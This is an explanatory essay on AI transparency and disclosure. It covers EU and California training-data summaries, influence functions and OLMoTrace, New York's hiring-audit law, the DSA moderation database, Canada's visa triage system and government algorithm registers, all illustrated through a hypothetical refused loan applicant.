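Molavi Vasse'i and McCrosky suggest judging transparency by whether people can understand the information and use it for what they need, such as challenging a decision. Applying this test to any explanation feature means asking what the user can do after reading the explanation and who must respond.

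A button on an advert may let people change their settings, but it doesn't by itself oblige anyone to discuss why an advertiser targeted them. A source link lets a reader check a claim and stop relying on it if it is false, though the company may never correct it. A reasoning panel may help a loan officer decide to overrule the software, but Ana can't overrule it, so the panel would only give her something to disagree with.

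The lender could instead tell Ana that it used a figure of 25 percent for her debt payments, taken from a credit file dated 3 March. It could include a link for sending proof that the figure is wrong, and promise that a named officer will reconsider the application within 14 days. Ana would learn less about the model than she might from a reasoning panel, but she could correct the mistake and the lender would have to reply. If it missed the deadline, she would still need a court, an ombudsman or a supervisor with the power to make it answer.

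## What can be disclosed about training data, and what does it explain?

Ana can check the figures in her own file, but a learned model also depends on other people's data. If the lender had trained its formula on past loans, the 5 points it gives for each year at an address would reflect how earlier borrowers repaid them.

Say the lender's records cover 50 borrowers who had spent less than three years at their address, and 40 of them repaid. Among borrowers who had stayed longer, 95 percent repaid, so the training procedure rewards long residence. But 8 of the 10 newcomers who defaulted had worked at the same factory, which closed. Without those eight, 40 of 42 newcomers repaid, or about 95 percent, the same as the other group. Ana never worked at the factory, but she loses points because of those defaults. A feature attribution would correctly show that her short residence counted against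 her, but it wouldn't show that the factory was the reason.

A document can describe the training data as a whole, including where it came from, whom it leaves out, who holds rights in it and whether it contains personal data. Finding out which examples shaped one output, such as Ana's score, requires a calculation that involves the model itself. The disclosure laws in the EU and California require only documents.

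### Datasheets

In 2018 Timnit Gebru and colleagues borrowed an idea from electronics, where components come with a datasheet describing how they perform and how to use them. Their paper, *Datasheets for Datasets*, listed questions for dataset creators about why they made the dataset, what it contains, how they collected and cleaned it, what it is suitable for and who will maintain it. One question is whether the data are a sample of something larger and, if so, whether the sample is representative. To answer it, Ana's lender would have to disclose that its records include only people it approved, in one region and over a few years. A reader who knew the region might then ask about the factory.

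Datasheets were voluntary, and voluntary documentation tends to be patchy. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) cites an analysis in which only 44.2 percent of the models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, had a model card.

The AI Act will require providers of credit scoring and other high-risk systems to document their training data, using datasheets where relevant. The EU has postponed this duty, along with the other high-risk rules, to December 2027. The documentation will be for authorities, and Ana will have no right to see it.

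### The EU's public summary

Article 53(1)(d) of the AI Act already requires providers of general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the content they used for training. This applies to the maker of a large language model that reads Ana's letter, but not to the maker of a formula trained on loan records.

The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out what the summary must contain. The provider identifies the model, describes the languages in the data and gives the date of the latest material. For each type of data, it ticks one of three size bands. The bands for text are less than 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and more than 10 trillion, so one model in the middle band could have been trained on 10,000 times as much text as another. The provider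 then describes its sources, how it respected rightsholders' opt-outs, and how it removed illegal content.

The Commission hopes the summary will make it easier for copyright holders and people whose personal data the provider used to exercise their rights. It also expects companies that build on a model to use the summary to judge how diverse the data were. But providers don't have to list individual works or give the proportions of the data mix. The summary also doesn't have to cover documents that a chatbot looks up while answering, unless the model learns from them.

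Providers of new models have had to publish training data summaries since 2 August 2025, while providers of models already on the market have until 2 August 2027. The AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body, has been able to enforce this requirement since 2 August 2026 and can fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It may check whether a provider has completed the template correctly, but it won't check whether a particular book or article was in the data.

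Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests to providers on 24 August and has opened a complaints tool. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the requests covered copyright, safety and cybersecurity. *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), from the Spanish website TIC's en la Web, reports that there were more than thirty recipients and that the copyright requests went especially to companies that had published no summary or had stayed out of voluntary talks.

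### More summaries, few details

Many companies seem to have published summaries because enforcement was approaching. In January 2026, Blankvoort and colleagues found only four documents labelled as summaries, none of them from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral or xAI. In August, AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) counted 39. The lab, based at Trinity College Dublin, now lists 80 in its tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, along with 46 models for which it believes a summary is required but could not find one.

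The lab grades each summary for transparency and usefulness, using 242 criteria that Blankvoort and colleagues developed. In August, most summaries got about a C for transparency and between C- and D for usefulness. Most providers named Common Crawl, a regularly updated public archive of web pages, but didn't state which version they had used. None listed the websites it had crawled itself, although the template asks for them.

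Small, open projects have earned the best grades. Apertus, a family of models from the Swiss AI Initiative, scored 92.9 percent for transparency and 97.1 percent for usefulness. Microsoft's Phi-4 model got a D and an F. Microsoft had published a document for it that resembled the template but wasn't labelled as a summary. When asked whether it had trained on public data, the company replied that "Microsoft follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information".

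A provider can earn a good grade by answering the template's questions without telling readers much. Bria AI, whose model was trained only on licensed data, scored 94.7 percent for usefulness, but the template calls for very little information about licensed data. In the original study, one researcher scored each summary and a second checked the scores with the first, so the scores do not reflect two independent judgements.

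### What OpenAI disclosed about GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) came out a month after enforcement began. The lab gave it a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness. The table compares the summary's answers about sources with the information requested in the template.

| Source | What the template asks for | OpenAI's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Public datasets | the name of each large one, with a link | Common Crawl, with no version or link |
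| Licensed data | yes or no, and the type of data | an added box marked "Other", with a note about "broad partnerships" |
| Other private datasets | names if publicly known, otherwise a description | data from "a diverse set of domains and contexts" |
| Crawled websites | the top 10 percent of domain names, by amount of content | kinds of site, such as research repositories and government resources |
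| User data | the services it came from | products such as ChatGPT and Codex, subject to opt-outs |
| AI-generated data | the models that produced it | GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4, plus unnamed internal and third-party models |

("Large" means more than 3 percent of the public data of that type.)

Some of this is useful. A website owner learns that OpenAI's crawler is called GPTBot and that OpenAI designed it to obey robots.txt, a file that tells crawlers which pages to leave alone, so the owner can block it from now on. A ChatGPT user learns that OpenAI may have trained the model on their conversations unless they opted out. Anyone can see that some of the data date from as late as August 2026 and that some were written by earlier GPT models.

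But a novelist can't find out whether OpenAI used her books, and a newspaper can't find out whether its site was among the main sources. A lender that wants to use the model can't learn how much of the data concerns lending, or which countries' lending practices it describes. OpenAI ticked the highest size band for text, images, audio and video. Maynard, who has compiled the summaries into a dataset, found the same answers for Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.5 and Muse Spark, so readers can't use the bands to rank the models' training data by size.

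In their summary for Bielik, a Polish model, its makers mention Polish and EU legal and administrative texts, and Wikipedia pages in Silesian and Kashubian. Even this little detail could be useful to a company that receives letters in Polish. However, Bielik is adapted from a Mistral model, and a summary for an adapted model has to cover only the data used for the adaptation.

If a developer doesn't name its training sources, a copyright claim may fail before a court considers the law. The publisher Like Company sued Google over the use of its articles, and the case reached the EU's Court of Justice. Szpunar (2026), in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, advised the court that nothing supported the assumption that Google had trained Gemini on those articles, so the questions about training were hypothetical and inadmissible. His opinion doesn't bind the court. He accepted that the Gemini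 chatbot had presumably used the articles to answer queries, a kind of use that the template leaves out.

### California's AB 2013

California's law, AB 2013, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to generative AI systems available to Californians, so it wouldn't cover Ana's formula either. Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026) reports that developers must post a "high-level summary" of their training datasets that addresses twelve topics, including where the data came from, when the developer collected them, and whether they contain copyrighted or personal material. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) traces this law and the EU's partly to academics who had called for "nutrition facts" for AI.

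California doesn't provide a detailed template, and OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* covers all of the company's systems in a few paragraphs. A reader learns much less from it than from the EU summary. It says the data may include copyrighted material and personal information, and puts the amount at "trillions of tokens", but doesn't name any dataset or owner.

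The two documents are also hard to reconcile. In its California document, OpenAI states that it began collecting data in about 2018. Its EU summary for GPT-6 Astra gives the crawling period as approximately March 2013 to May 2026, although the company was founded in 2015. The 2013 date may refer to the age of the pages or to crawls by others, but OpenAI doesn't explain it in either document.

Elon Musk's company xAI sued to stop California's AI training data disclosure law. In its motion for an injunction, quoted in Bloomberg Law's *xAI Moves to Block California Law Over AI Training Data Sharing* (2026), it argued that the law would "eviscerate" trade secret protection, was too vague and took its property without compensation. It also claimed the law violated its right to free speech. In March 2026 District Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law because, according to Claims Journal's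 *xAI Loses Bid to Halt California AI Data Disclosure Law* (2026), the company had not shown it was likely to win.

xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, and the law remains in force unless the court blocks it. CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026), a page by an advocacy group that supports the law, anticipated a decision before the end of 2026. The legal publication Lawfare expects the free-speech ruling to influence how courts treat other AI transparency laws. Meanwhile, xAI has published an EU summary for Grok 4.5, so it evidently can describe its data in public to some extent.

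### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Neither law produces a single measure for comparing companies. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, 20 of which concern data. These cover whether a company discloses, for example, its five largest sources of licensed data and what it paid for them, the mix of languages in its data, and whether any outsider has direct access to the data. Seven companies prepared their own reports, and the researchers gathered public information about the other six.

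The average score was about 41 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 2023 average of 37. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Training data was among the subjects companies disclosed least about. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it used to measure its model's abilities, so readers can't tell how much of a high test score comes from training on the questions.

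Wan and colleagues interpret the lower average as a decline in transparency. They also changed the indicators and added companies, which may explain some of the fall. But Mistral's score fell by 37 points and Meta's by 29, and some companies stopped publishing certain figures. AI21 Labs, for instance, no longer disclosed how much computing power it had used for training.

A company can look transparent on the index and much less so under the EU rules. IBM and Writer were two of the index's three top scorers, yet the AI Accountability Lab couldn't find EU summaries for IBM's Granite 4.1 and 4.2 or Writer's Palmyra X5 and X6. Wan and colleagues point out that companies that prepare reports for the index score considerably higher. A high score therefore partly reflects the effort a company put into the index itself.

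### Which examples shaped one output?

A complete list of training sources wouldn't show why Ana lost points. That requires measuring influence, which is how an output would change if the developer removed a training example and retrained the model.

A very simple model might predict Ana's chance of repaying from the 50 newcomers in the lender's records. Since 40 of them repaid, it would predict 80 percent. Without one of the borrowers who defaulted, it would predict 40 out of 49, or 81.6 percent. That borrower's influence on the prediction for Ana is about 1.6 percentage points.

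Retraining is easy with 50 borrowers, but a large language model learns from trillions of tokens, and nobody can retrain it once for every document. In 2017 Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang adapted an older statistical shortcut, the influence function, to modern machine learning. It estimates the effect of removing an example z on the output f for a case x without any retraining:

influence ≈ (1/n) × ∇f(x)ᵀ × H⁻¹ × ∇L(z)

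Here n is the number of training examples. The term ∇L(z) describes how the model's error on z changes when its parameters change slightly, and so how strongly z was pulling on them. H measures how sharply the average error over all the examples curves as the parameters move. The sharper the curve, the less the parameters shift when z is removed. Finally, ∇f(x) describes how the output for x responds to the parameters, and is used to convert that shift into a change in the output.

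The simple model has one parameter, its prediction of 0.80. If we measure error as half the squared difference between the prediction and the outcome, ∇f(x) and H are both 1. For a borrower who defaulted, the outcome is 0, so ∇L(z) is 0.80. The formula gives 0.80 / 50, or 1.6 percentage points, and the exact answer is 1.63.

The shortcut works less well for groups. Removing all eight factory workers raises the prediction by 15.2 points, from 80 to 95.2 percent, but their eight separate estimates add up to only 12.8. The same problem can be much worse in a language model, whose training data may contain hundreds of near-copies of a text. Removing any one of them would change almost nothing, so each would appear to have little influence even if the model relied heavily on what they had in common.

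The formula also assumes that training has brought the model to a point of minimum error, where any small change to its parameters would increase the error. Large neural networks don't meet this condition. Developers usually stop training them earlier, and many different parameter settings may fit the data equally well. H is also too big to calculate exactly for a model with billions of parameters. In 2020 Samyadeep Basu and colleagues found that the estimates were often poor for deep networks. Juhan Bae and colleagues argued in 2022 that the estimates measure something somewhat different, closer to how the model would change if it kept most of what it had learned and adjusted only slightly.

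Researchers at Anthropic nevertheless applied an approximate version to language models with up to 52 billion parameters in 2023. In the larger models, the most influential passages more often shared the output's theme than its wording. These results suggest what kinds of text a model draws on, but they are weak evidence about any single document, because retraining models of that size to check the estimates would cost far too much. The method also requires the model's parameters and training data, which an applicant never has.

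### Finding similar text

Searching the training data for matching text is much faster. In 2025 the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit that publishes the training data of its OLMo language models, released OLMoTrace. The tool finds long stretches of a model's answer that appear word for word in the training data, keeps the more distinctive ones and shows the documents that contain them. It searches trillions of tokens in a few seconds.

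A tool that matches a model's output to its training data can reveal that the model has copied a supposedly original sentence, or that a false claim also appears on an unreliable website. A match doesn't prove that the model got the sentence from that document, and the tool's makers warn users against reading matches as causes. The model may have learned the same phrase from thousands of other pages, or put it together from documents that express the idea in different words.

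If the language model writes that Ana's "debt payments are too high for her income", OLMoTrace would probably find similar wording on personal-finance websites. That might explain where the wording came from, but not why the model recommended refusing her. If her surname affected the recommendation, the training documents that caused this might never mention loans, and a search for matching phrases would miss them.

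The tool works only because the institute published its data. Nobody outside OpenAI could build a similar tool for GPT-6 Astra from a summary that names only Common Crawl.

### Reasons for keeping data private

xAI has gone to court to object to disclosure on the grounds of trade secrecy. Rivals could save time and money if they knew which sources a company had found worth using, how it filtered them and in what proportions it mixed them. The Commission's template therefore leaves out the proportions and requires less detail about private data than about public data. The objection is weaker for the names of crawled websites, because site owners can already see in their server logs which crawlers visit, though not whether the company used the pages for training. When an individual asks about a decision, courts can weigh a trade secret against that person's interests, but for a public summary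 the balance has to be struck once for everyone.

Disclosure also makes companies easier to sue. Wan and colleagues mention that Anthropic settled one copyright case, *Bartz v. Anthropic*, for $1.5 billion, so lawyers have good reason to recommend vague summaries. That doesn't justify the vagueness, because one of the summary's stated purposes is to help rightsholders enforce their rights. A company that publishes its sources has a fair complaint if it attracts lawsuits while competitors disclose nothing and go unpunished. The remedy is to enforce the template against every company.

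Privacy is a good reason not to publish a model's training data itself. The data may include personal details from web pages that their owners have since deleted, and a public copy would make those details available again. A list of the domains the data came from reveals far less about individuals.

Such a list could still be very long. If a provider had crawled 20 million domains, the top 10 percent would contain 2 million names, but a publisher would only need to search for its own. The Commission allows providers to supply the list as a downloadable file, and recommends but doesn't require that they answer questions about domains that aren't on it. A provider could answer only people who prove they own the domain, which would help a newspaper without giving competitors the whole list.

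Giving vetted researchers access to training data could resolve questions that no list can. The EU's Digital Services Act already lets approved researchers request data from very large online platforms, and a similar scheme could let them study training data under confidentiality rules. They could look for missing groups, personal information and test questions, and publish their conclusions without the underlying records. Much would depend on who approved the researchers and whether the company could block their findings. At Ana's lender, a researcher with access to the loan records could remove the eight factory workers, retrain the formula and find out how much a year at the same address is really worth in points.

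## Do public disclosure rules make organisations answer for their AI?

The EU's requirement for training-data summaries is one of several rules that make organisations publish information about their AI. New York City makes some employers publish bias audits of their hiring software. The EU makes online platforms file their moderation decisions in a public database, and Canada's federal government publishes assessments of its own automated systems. Lawmakers hope organisations will behave better if outsiders can see what they are doing.

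### How publication is supposed to work

In *Full Disclosure* (2007), Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil describe disclosure as a chain of events in which readers find the information, understand it and change what they do, and the organisation notices and improves. One of their examples is the hygiene grade that restaurants in Los Angeles County have had to display since 1998. Diners see a C in the window before going in, and the restaurant loses customers until it cleans its kitchen.

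The evidence for that example has weakened. In 2003 Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie credited the grades with a 20 percent fall in hospital admissions for food-borne illness. In 2019 Daniel Ho and colleagues found that the result didn't hold up with better data, because a large salmonella outbreak had pushed up the figures across Southern California before grading began. Fung, Graham and Weil may still be right about what disclosure needs in order to work, but it is now less certain that even a simple, visible grade is effective.

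Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider argue in *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014) that mandated disclosure usually fails. It works only if lawmakers choose the right information, organisations present it well, and ordinary people read it, understand it and use it. Each new notice also leaves people with less attention for the others. Lawmakers keep passing such rules because they cost the government little and few people oppose them.

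Disclosure rules can work even if most people never read the disclosures, because a journalist, lawyer or researcher can read them on behalf of thousands. An applicant who has never heard of a bias audit may benefit because somebody else studied it. But the rules still depend on an expert who can use the information and somebody who will act on the findings.

Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford raised a deeper objection in *Seeing without Knowing* (2018), that people can see a system without understanding it, and understand it without being able to govern it. *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems* (Murray-Rust, Alfrink and Zaga, 2025) summarises their argument as being that the transparency ideal equates seeing with knowing and assumes that a system will not change while people look at it. Ananny and Crawford recommended looking across a system, at the people and institutions around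 the model, as well as inside it.

A defender of disclosure can accept most of Ananny and Crawford's argument, which shows that publication isn't enough. But their own proposal also requires disclosure, though of different things. Nobody can examine the institutions around a model without knowing who bought it, what they wanted it for and who checks it.

### New York's hiring audits

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, applies to employers that use automated tools to "substantially assist or replace" human discretion in hiring or promotion. These employers must have an independent auditor check the tool for bias every year. They must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates that they use the tool.

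The main figure in an audit is the impact ratio, which is a group's success rate divided by the most successful group's rate. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, the women's ratio is 0.45 / 0.50, or 0.9. US agencies treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination, a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 doesn't set a minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool.

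For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched for audit reports and notices from 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer, as a determined job-seeker might. Their searches and the employers' replies turned up 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York, 14 had posted an audit and 12 had posted a notice.

The other employers may not have broken the law. It covers an employer's tool only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers could use identical software and have different duties, and each decides for itself whether its tool is covered. An employer with no audit on its website may have no such tool, may consider its tool exempt or may be ignoring the law, and an outsider can't tell which. The researchers call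 this "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered their questions, 23 said the law didn't apply to them.

The law did affect at least one employer, which told the researchers that it had chosen not to use its automated tools for New York jobs. Others seem to have responded by withholding their results. In interviews for a companion study, several auditors said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Their lawyers may have had good reason to advise this, since a published ratio below 0.8 could help somebody sue for discrimination, and a lawsuit can cost far more than the city's fines.

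Job-seekers could do little with the documents even when they found them. None of the audit reports explained the results well enough to help them decide whether to apply. The notice has to tell candidates that they can ask for another selection process, but the employer doesn't have to provide one unless another law requires it, so for most people the only sure way to avoid the tool is not to apply.

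### What the audits leave out

Experts also had trouble finding the audits. For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent hundreds of hours over more than a year collecting every audit they could find. By November 2024 they had 116 audits from 44 reports. The city had no central collection, and some employers and auditors had replaced old reports with new ones at the same web address, so the earlier results disappeared unless someone had saved a copy.

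In *Null Compliance*, nine of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8. In the larger collection, 53 percent of audits contained at least one ratio below 0.8. Both findings can be true because one audit can contain dozens of ratios, but they give very different impressions of how often hiring tools produce low ratios.

Neither figure is reliable, because 83 percent of the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants. Suppose the tool in the example above also assessed 50 people whose sex the employer didn't know. If all of them were women and the tool rejected them all, it advanced 45 of 150 women, or 30 percent, and the true ratio is 0.6 instead of 0.9. If it advanced them all, women did better than men. Gerchick and colleagues calculated this range for each published ratio and found that 70 percent of the ratios could be below 0.8. This test is deliberately extreme, since the missing people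 are unlikely to all belong to one group. When the researchers assumed that the missing people resembled the known ones, the share fell to 28 percent.

Some audits didn't measure the employer's own hiring. The law lets auditors use test data if there are too few real applicants, and some auditors generated applicants' scores with a random-number function. The law also lets employers pool their data with other users of the same software. An employer can therefore publish an audit that includes few or none of its own applicants, and readers often can't tell. Such an audit may comply with the law without showing whether that employer's use of the tool is discriminatory.

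### Who checked the employers

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, relied on complaints to find violations. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, called this enforcement "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a law firm's account of the review, reports that when the Comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 hotline, 75 percent of the calls were misdirected and never reached the department.

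The department had also examined 32 of the published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. An expert reader could therefore learn something from these documents despite their gaps, but the department, which can impose fines of up to $1,500 per violation per day, had missed most of these potential problems. According to DLA Piper, it hadn't used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

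The department accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations and now has more resources to carry them out. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a client alert from another law firm, reports that the department has a larger budget, more staff, a new research and analytics division and a commissioner, Sam Levine, who is interested in algorithmic decisions. The firm advises companies to list their automated hiring tools before the department contacts them. The prospect of an investigation may do more for compliance than the publication rule has done, because an investigator, unlike a job-seeker reading the employer's website, can demand the records that show how much weight the employer gives to a score.

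### Billions of moderation decisions

The EU's Digital Services Act avoids two of New York's problems by collecting disclosures in one place and in one format. When an online platform removes a post, hides it or suspends an account, it must send the user a statement of reasons and file a copy, without personal data, in a public database. In August 2026 the European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* held 3.71 billion statements from the previous 180 days, or more than 20 million a day, filed by 365 platforms. The platforms had marked 42 percent of the decisions as fully automated.

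Maynard's monthly breakdown, also titled *DSA Transparency Database*, shows that a few marketplaces account for most of the total, which makes it less impressive than it looks. Google Shopping alone can report hundreds of millions of removed product listings in a month. The most common reason in the database is "Other violation of provider's terms and conditions", from which a reader learns almost nothing. *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (2025) blames the design of the reporting tools as well as the platforms, because a platform can meet the formal requirements with minimal or vague details.

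The largest platforms had to assess and reduce risks to elections, so their moderation might have changed around the 2024 European Parliament vote. In *When Transparency Falls Short*, Tessa, Shahi and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.58 billion statements that the eight largest social media platforms had submitted to the database over eight months, and found no meaningful change at that time. They couldn't tell whether the platforms had done nothing different or the database didn't show what they did.

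Platforms also publish periodic reports with their total numbers of moderation actions. Since July 2025, the EU has required a common template for these reports, so researchers can compare them with the database by computer. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) made this comparison for the second half of 2025 in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, using 630 million statements. The table's two columns, which should match, show how many actions the platforms took on their own initiative against content that broke their terms.

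| Platform | Actions in the public database (millions) | Actions in the platform's own report (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.87 | 171.81 |
| Instagram | 53.09 | 55.92 |
| TikTok | 169.18 | 258.69 |
| Snapchat | 0.69 | 19.79 |
| LinkedIn | 0.15 | 4.01 |
| YouTube (without adverts) | 0.17 | 29.95 |

The figures in Facebook's and Instagram's own reports nearly match those in the database, which suggests that consistent reporting is possible even at this scale. YouTube's report contains about 176 times as many actions as the database. Snapchat's report lists 2,961 actions that began with a user flagging illegal content, while the database lists 1.76 million.

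The records are also unreliable on automation. X marked nearly all its decisions as non-automated, although it often acted almost instantly. Facebook and Instagram described extensive automated moderation in their reports but marked no decisions in the database as fully automated. The Commission's 42 percent therefore depends on how each platform fills in the form. Platforms are supposed to file "without undue delay", but X filed almost nothing for the first 56 days of the period, and its median delay was 30.9 days.

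Because the data were comparable, Trujillo and colleagues could prove that a named company's public statements contradict each other, which New York's researchers could not. A regulator could ask YouTube to explain the 30 million missing actions. But nobody can tell from the database whether any decision was right, because the statements don't include the post or a link to it. A platform could delete millions of harmless posts and still have an excellent record in the database, as long as it filed every statement correctly and on time.

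### Canada's visa triage system

Canada's immigration department uses an algorithm to sort applications for temporary resident visas, which visitors need. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) compared what the government had published about this system with what applicants wrote about their visas on Reddit.

Before a federal department uses such a system, it must complete an algorithmic impact assessment. This questionnaire scores the system's risks and assigns it one of four impact levels, with stricter safeguards at higher levels. The assessment for the visa system contains 65 questions about risk and 41 about measures to reduce it. It places the system at level 2, "moderate", which requires an outside review, basic bias testing, quarterly reviews, a way for staff to override the system and a way for people to challenge the outcome.

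A reader learns a fair amount from it. The system sorts applications by complexity. It can decide on its own that a routine applicant is eligible, but it can't refuse anyone. An officer still checks whether the applicant is admissible and makes the final decision. The officer doesn't see the system's rules or analysis, so that these don't influence the officer. The government also published a review by the National Research Council, a public research body. The reviewers identified the model as a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions, and praised its transparency. They suggested trying more complex models too, but the department kept the decision tree because it was easier to explain.

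Rudin would approve of that choice. But an interpretable model helps only the people who can see it, and the assessment gives little detail about which facts the system uses or how it defines a complex case. Only nine of the 65 risk questions ask for a long written answer. The assessment also mentions bias tests, audit trails and data checks, but repeatedly notes that the documents behind them aren't public. An outsider can see that the department reported bias tests, but not what the tests found.

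Das and colleagues collected about 3,200 posts from five Reddit forums on Canadian immigration. Software grouped the posts by topic, and three groups, about 5 percent of the posts, dealt specifically with temporary resident visas. One post described a friend who needed a visa for a layover of about four hours. The friend had reported having 1,500 Canadian dollars for the stay, and the refusal letter called his finances insufficient. "Is this not enough?" the poster asked. Other users typically answered such questions with advice based on their own cases, such as showing proof of property or of a job to return to.

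Other posters tried to work out how long they would have to wait. One wrote that the official processing time had risen from around 210 days to over 390, and another had just received a decision after 270. A pregnant woman who wanted her parents' support around the birth had already applied twice for visas for them. She asked whether to try a special visa for parents and grandparents now or wait until the next year, because she feared another refusal would hurt their later chances. An Afghan living in Kuwait asked how much money to show in the bank, and whether to apply alone or with the family. Several wondered whether their nationality or an American visa would make a difference.

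The government's documents describe how the department supervises its system, which could help an auditor, but they didn't answer the applicants' questions about how much money was enough, whether nationality counted and when a decision would come. The assessment covers bias by gender, but it doesn't substantially address nationality or wealth. It rates the effect on people's rights and freedoms as "little to no impact", partly because the system can't refuse anyone, but this rating leaves out the effect of waiting. If the system speeds up routine cases, people with complicated cases may benefit least, and they often have the most at stake.

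Das and colleagues show convincingly that the two sets of concerns don't overlap, but their evidence doesn't show that the algorithm caused the applicants' problems. The Reddit posters rarely mentioned algorithms, and nobody knows how the system had sorted their applications. They are also not typical of all applicants. The transit passenger's refusal would have come from an officer, so even a complete copy of the decision tree wouldn't have explained it. He needed the officer to state how much money a four-hour stopover requires.

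The guesswork is harder for people with unusual cases, who are less likely to find somebody like them online. Das and colleagues also suggest that applicants who guess at the criteria may shape their applications to fit, which gives officers more to verify and could slow the process for everyone.

### Government algorithm registers

A register collects short descriptions of many public algorithms, so readers can find systems they didn't already know about. The UK and the Netherlands have national registers. A UK entry has a brief summary for the public and a longer section for specialists, which covers how staff use the tool and how people can appeal. A Dutch entry covers the system's purpose, legal basis, data, risks and human involvement.

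The UK government made its algorithmic transparency standard mandatory for central departments in February 2024. By January 2025 it had published only 33 records, according to Parliament's Public Accounts Committee. The Dutch algorithm register, open since December 2022, had several hundred entries by then, many of them from local government. But in 2024, 70 central government bodies told the Netherlands Court of Audit that they had 433 AI systems, and only 5 percent of those were in the register. Both registers have grown since, so these figures describe their early coverage.

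The Dutch figure looks worse but is more informative. A count of 33 records is hard to judge without knowing how many tools departments use. The Court of Audit could calculate the register's coverage because it had the authority to ask each body for a full list. Without such a list, a missing entry is as hard to interpret as a missing audit in New York.

New York City's list of its own algorithmic tools has the same weakness. The city relies on its agencies to declare which tools they use, according to the local politics magazine City & State (2026). The city's annual report in March 2026 listed a record number of tools, which could mean that agencies are using more AI or that they have become more honest about it.

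A longer register isn't necessarily more useful. Murray-Rust and colleagues borrow David Heald's distinction between "nominal" transparency, where organisations publish information that nobody can process, and "effective" transparency, where somebody can. The number of entries measures only nominal transparency. To measure effective transparency, a government would have to track how many people read the entries, how many asked a question or complained as a result, and how often an agency then changed its system.

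### When disclosure led to correction

A Dutch case shows how exposure can lead to a remedy. DUO, the agency that pays student grants, gives more money to students who live away from their parents. From 2012 to 2023 it used an algorithm to choose which of them to investigate for fraud. The algorithm's inputs were a student's age, type of education and distance from the parents' home. In June 2023 journalists reported that nearly all the accused students whose lawyers they had contacted came from migrant families. DUO stopped using the algorithm, and the government apologised in March 2024. That November the government set aside 61 million euros to repay more than 10,000 students.

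No student could have proved this from a single case, because nothing in the formula mentioned migration. The journalists could look for a pattern because they had lawyers' accounts of many cases. Researchers then compared DUO's selections with figures from the national statistics office, which holds data on family origins that DUO didn't have. The responsible minister could end the practice and pay people back. New York's job-seekers have had equally capable researchers, but the data had many gaps and the department that could have acted wasn't looking for problems.

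The information about DUO came from reporters and lawyers, not from a disclosure rule. The case therefore supports the idea that experts can read such information on the public's behalf, but it doesn't show that registers give experts the information they need.

A disclosure rule did lead to a correction in the case of TikTok's public collection of adverts, which the Digital Services Act requires. In May 2025 the Commission reached a preliminary finding that the collection fell short of the law. eucrim's *Overview of the Latest Developments Under the Digital Services Act* (2026) reports that in December TikTok made binding commitments to show each advert in full, including its links, and to update the collection within 24 hours. Anyone who has seen an advert on TikTok can compare it with its entry in the collection, and the Commission can fine a company that breaks its commitments. The success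 is modest, because TikTok promised only to fix the collection and had up to 12 months to do so. But researchers looking for scams or hidden political adverts will have better evidence.

The statements sent to users, who can appeal to the platform, have led to the largest number of corrections under the Act. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission reported on implementation of user speech rights* (2026) reports 165 million appeals over two years. Platforms reversed 30 percent of these decisions, or about 50 million. That isn't the error rate for moderation as a whole, because people mostly appeal when they think they have a good case, and platforms are judging their own work. But users who appeal know what the post contained, unlike researchers using the public database. The platform also has to answer the appeal, and the law doesn't let it rely entirely on software to do so.

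## How can explanation be built into governance?

A lender can give refused applicants the same advantages that social media users have when they appeal, but it has to prepare before it refuses anyone. Suppose Ana's lender prepares but still turns her down in March because its figures include the loan she has repaid. Its preparations affect whether anyone will find that mistake.

### Before the purchase

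A provider may agree to supply a simpler model or better logs to win a sale, but it has less reason to do so once the lender has signed the contract.

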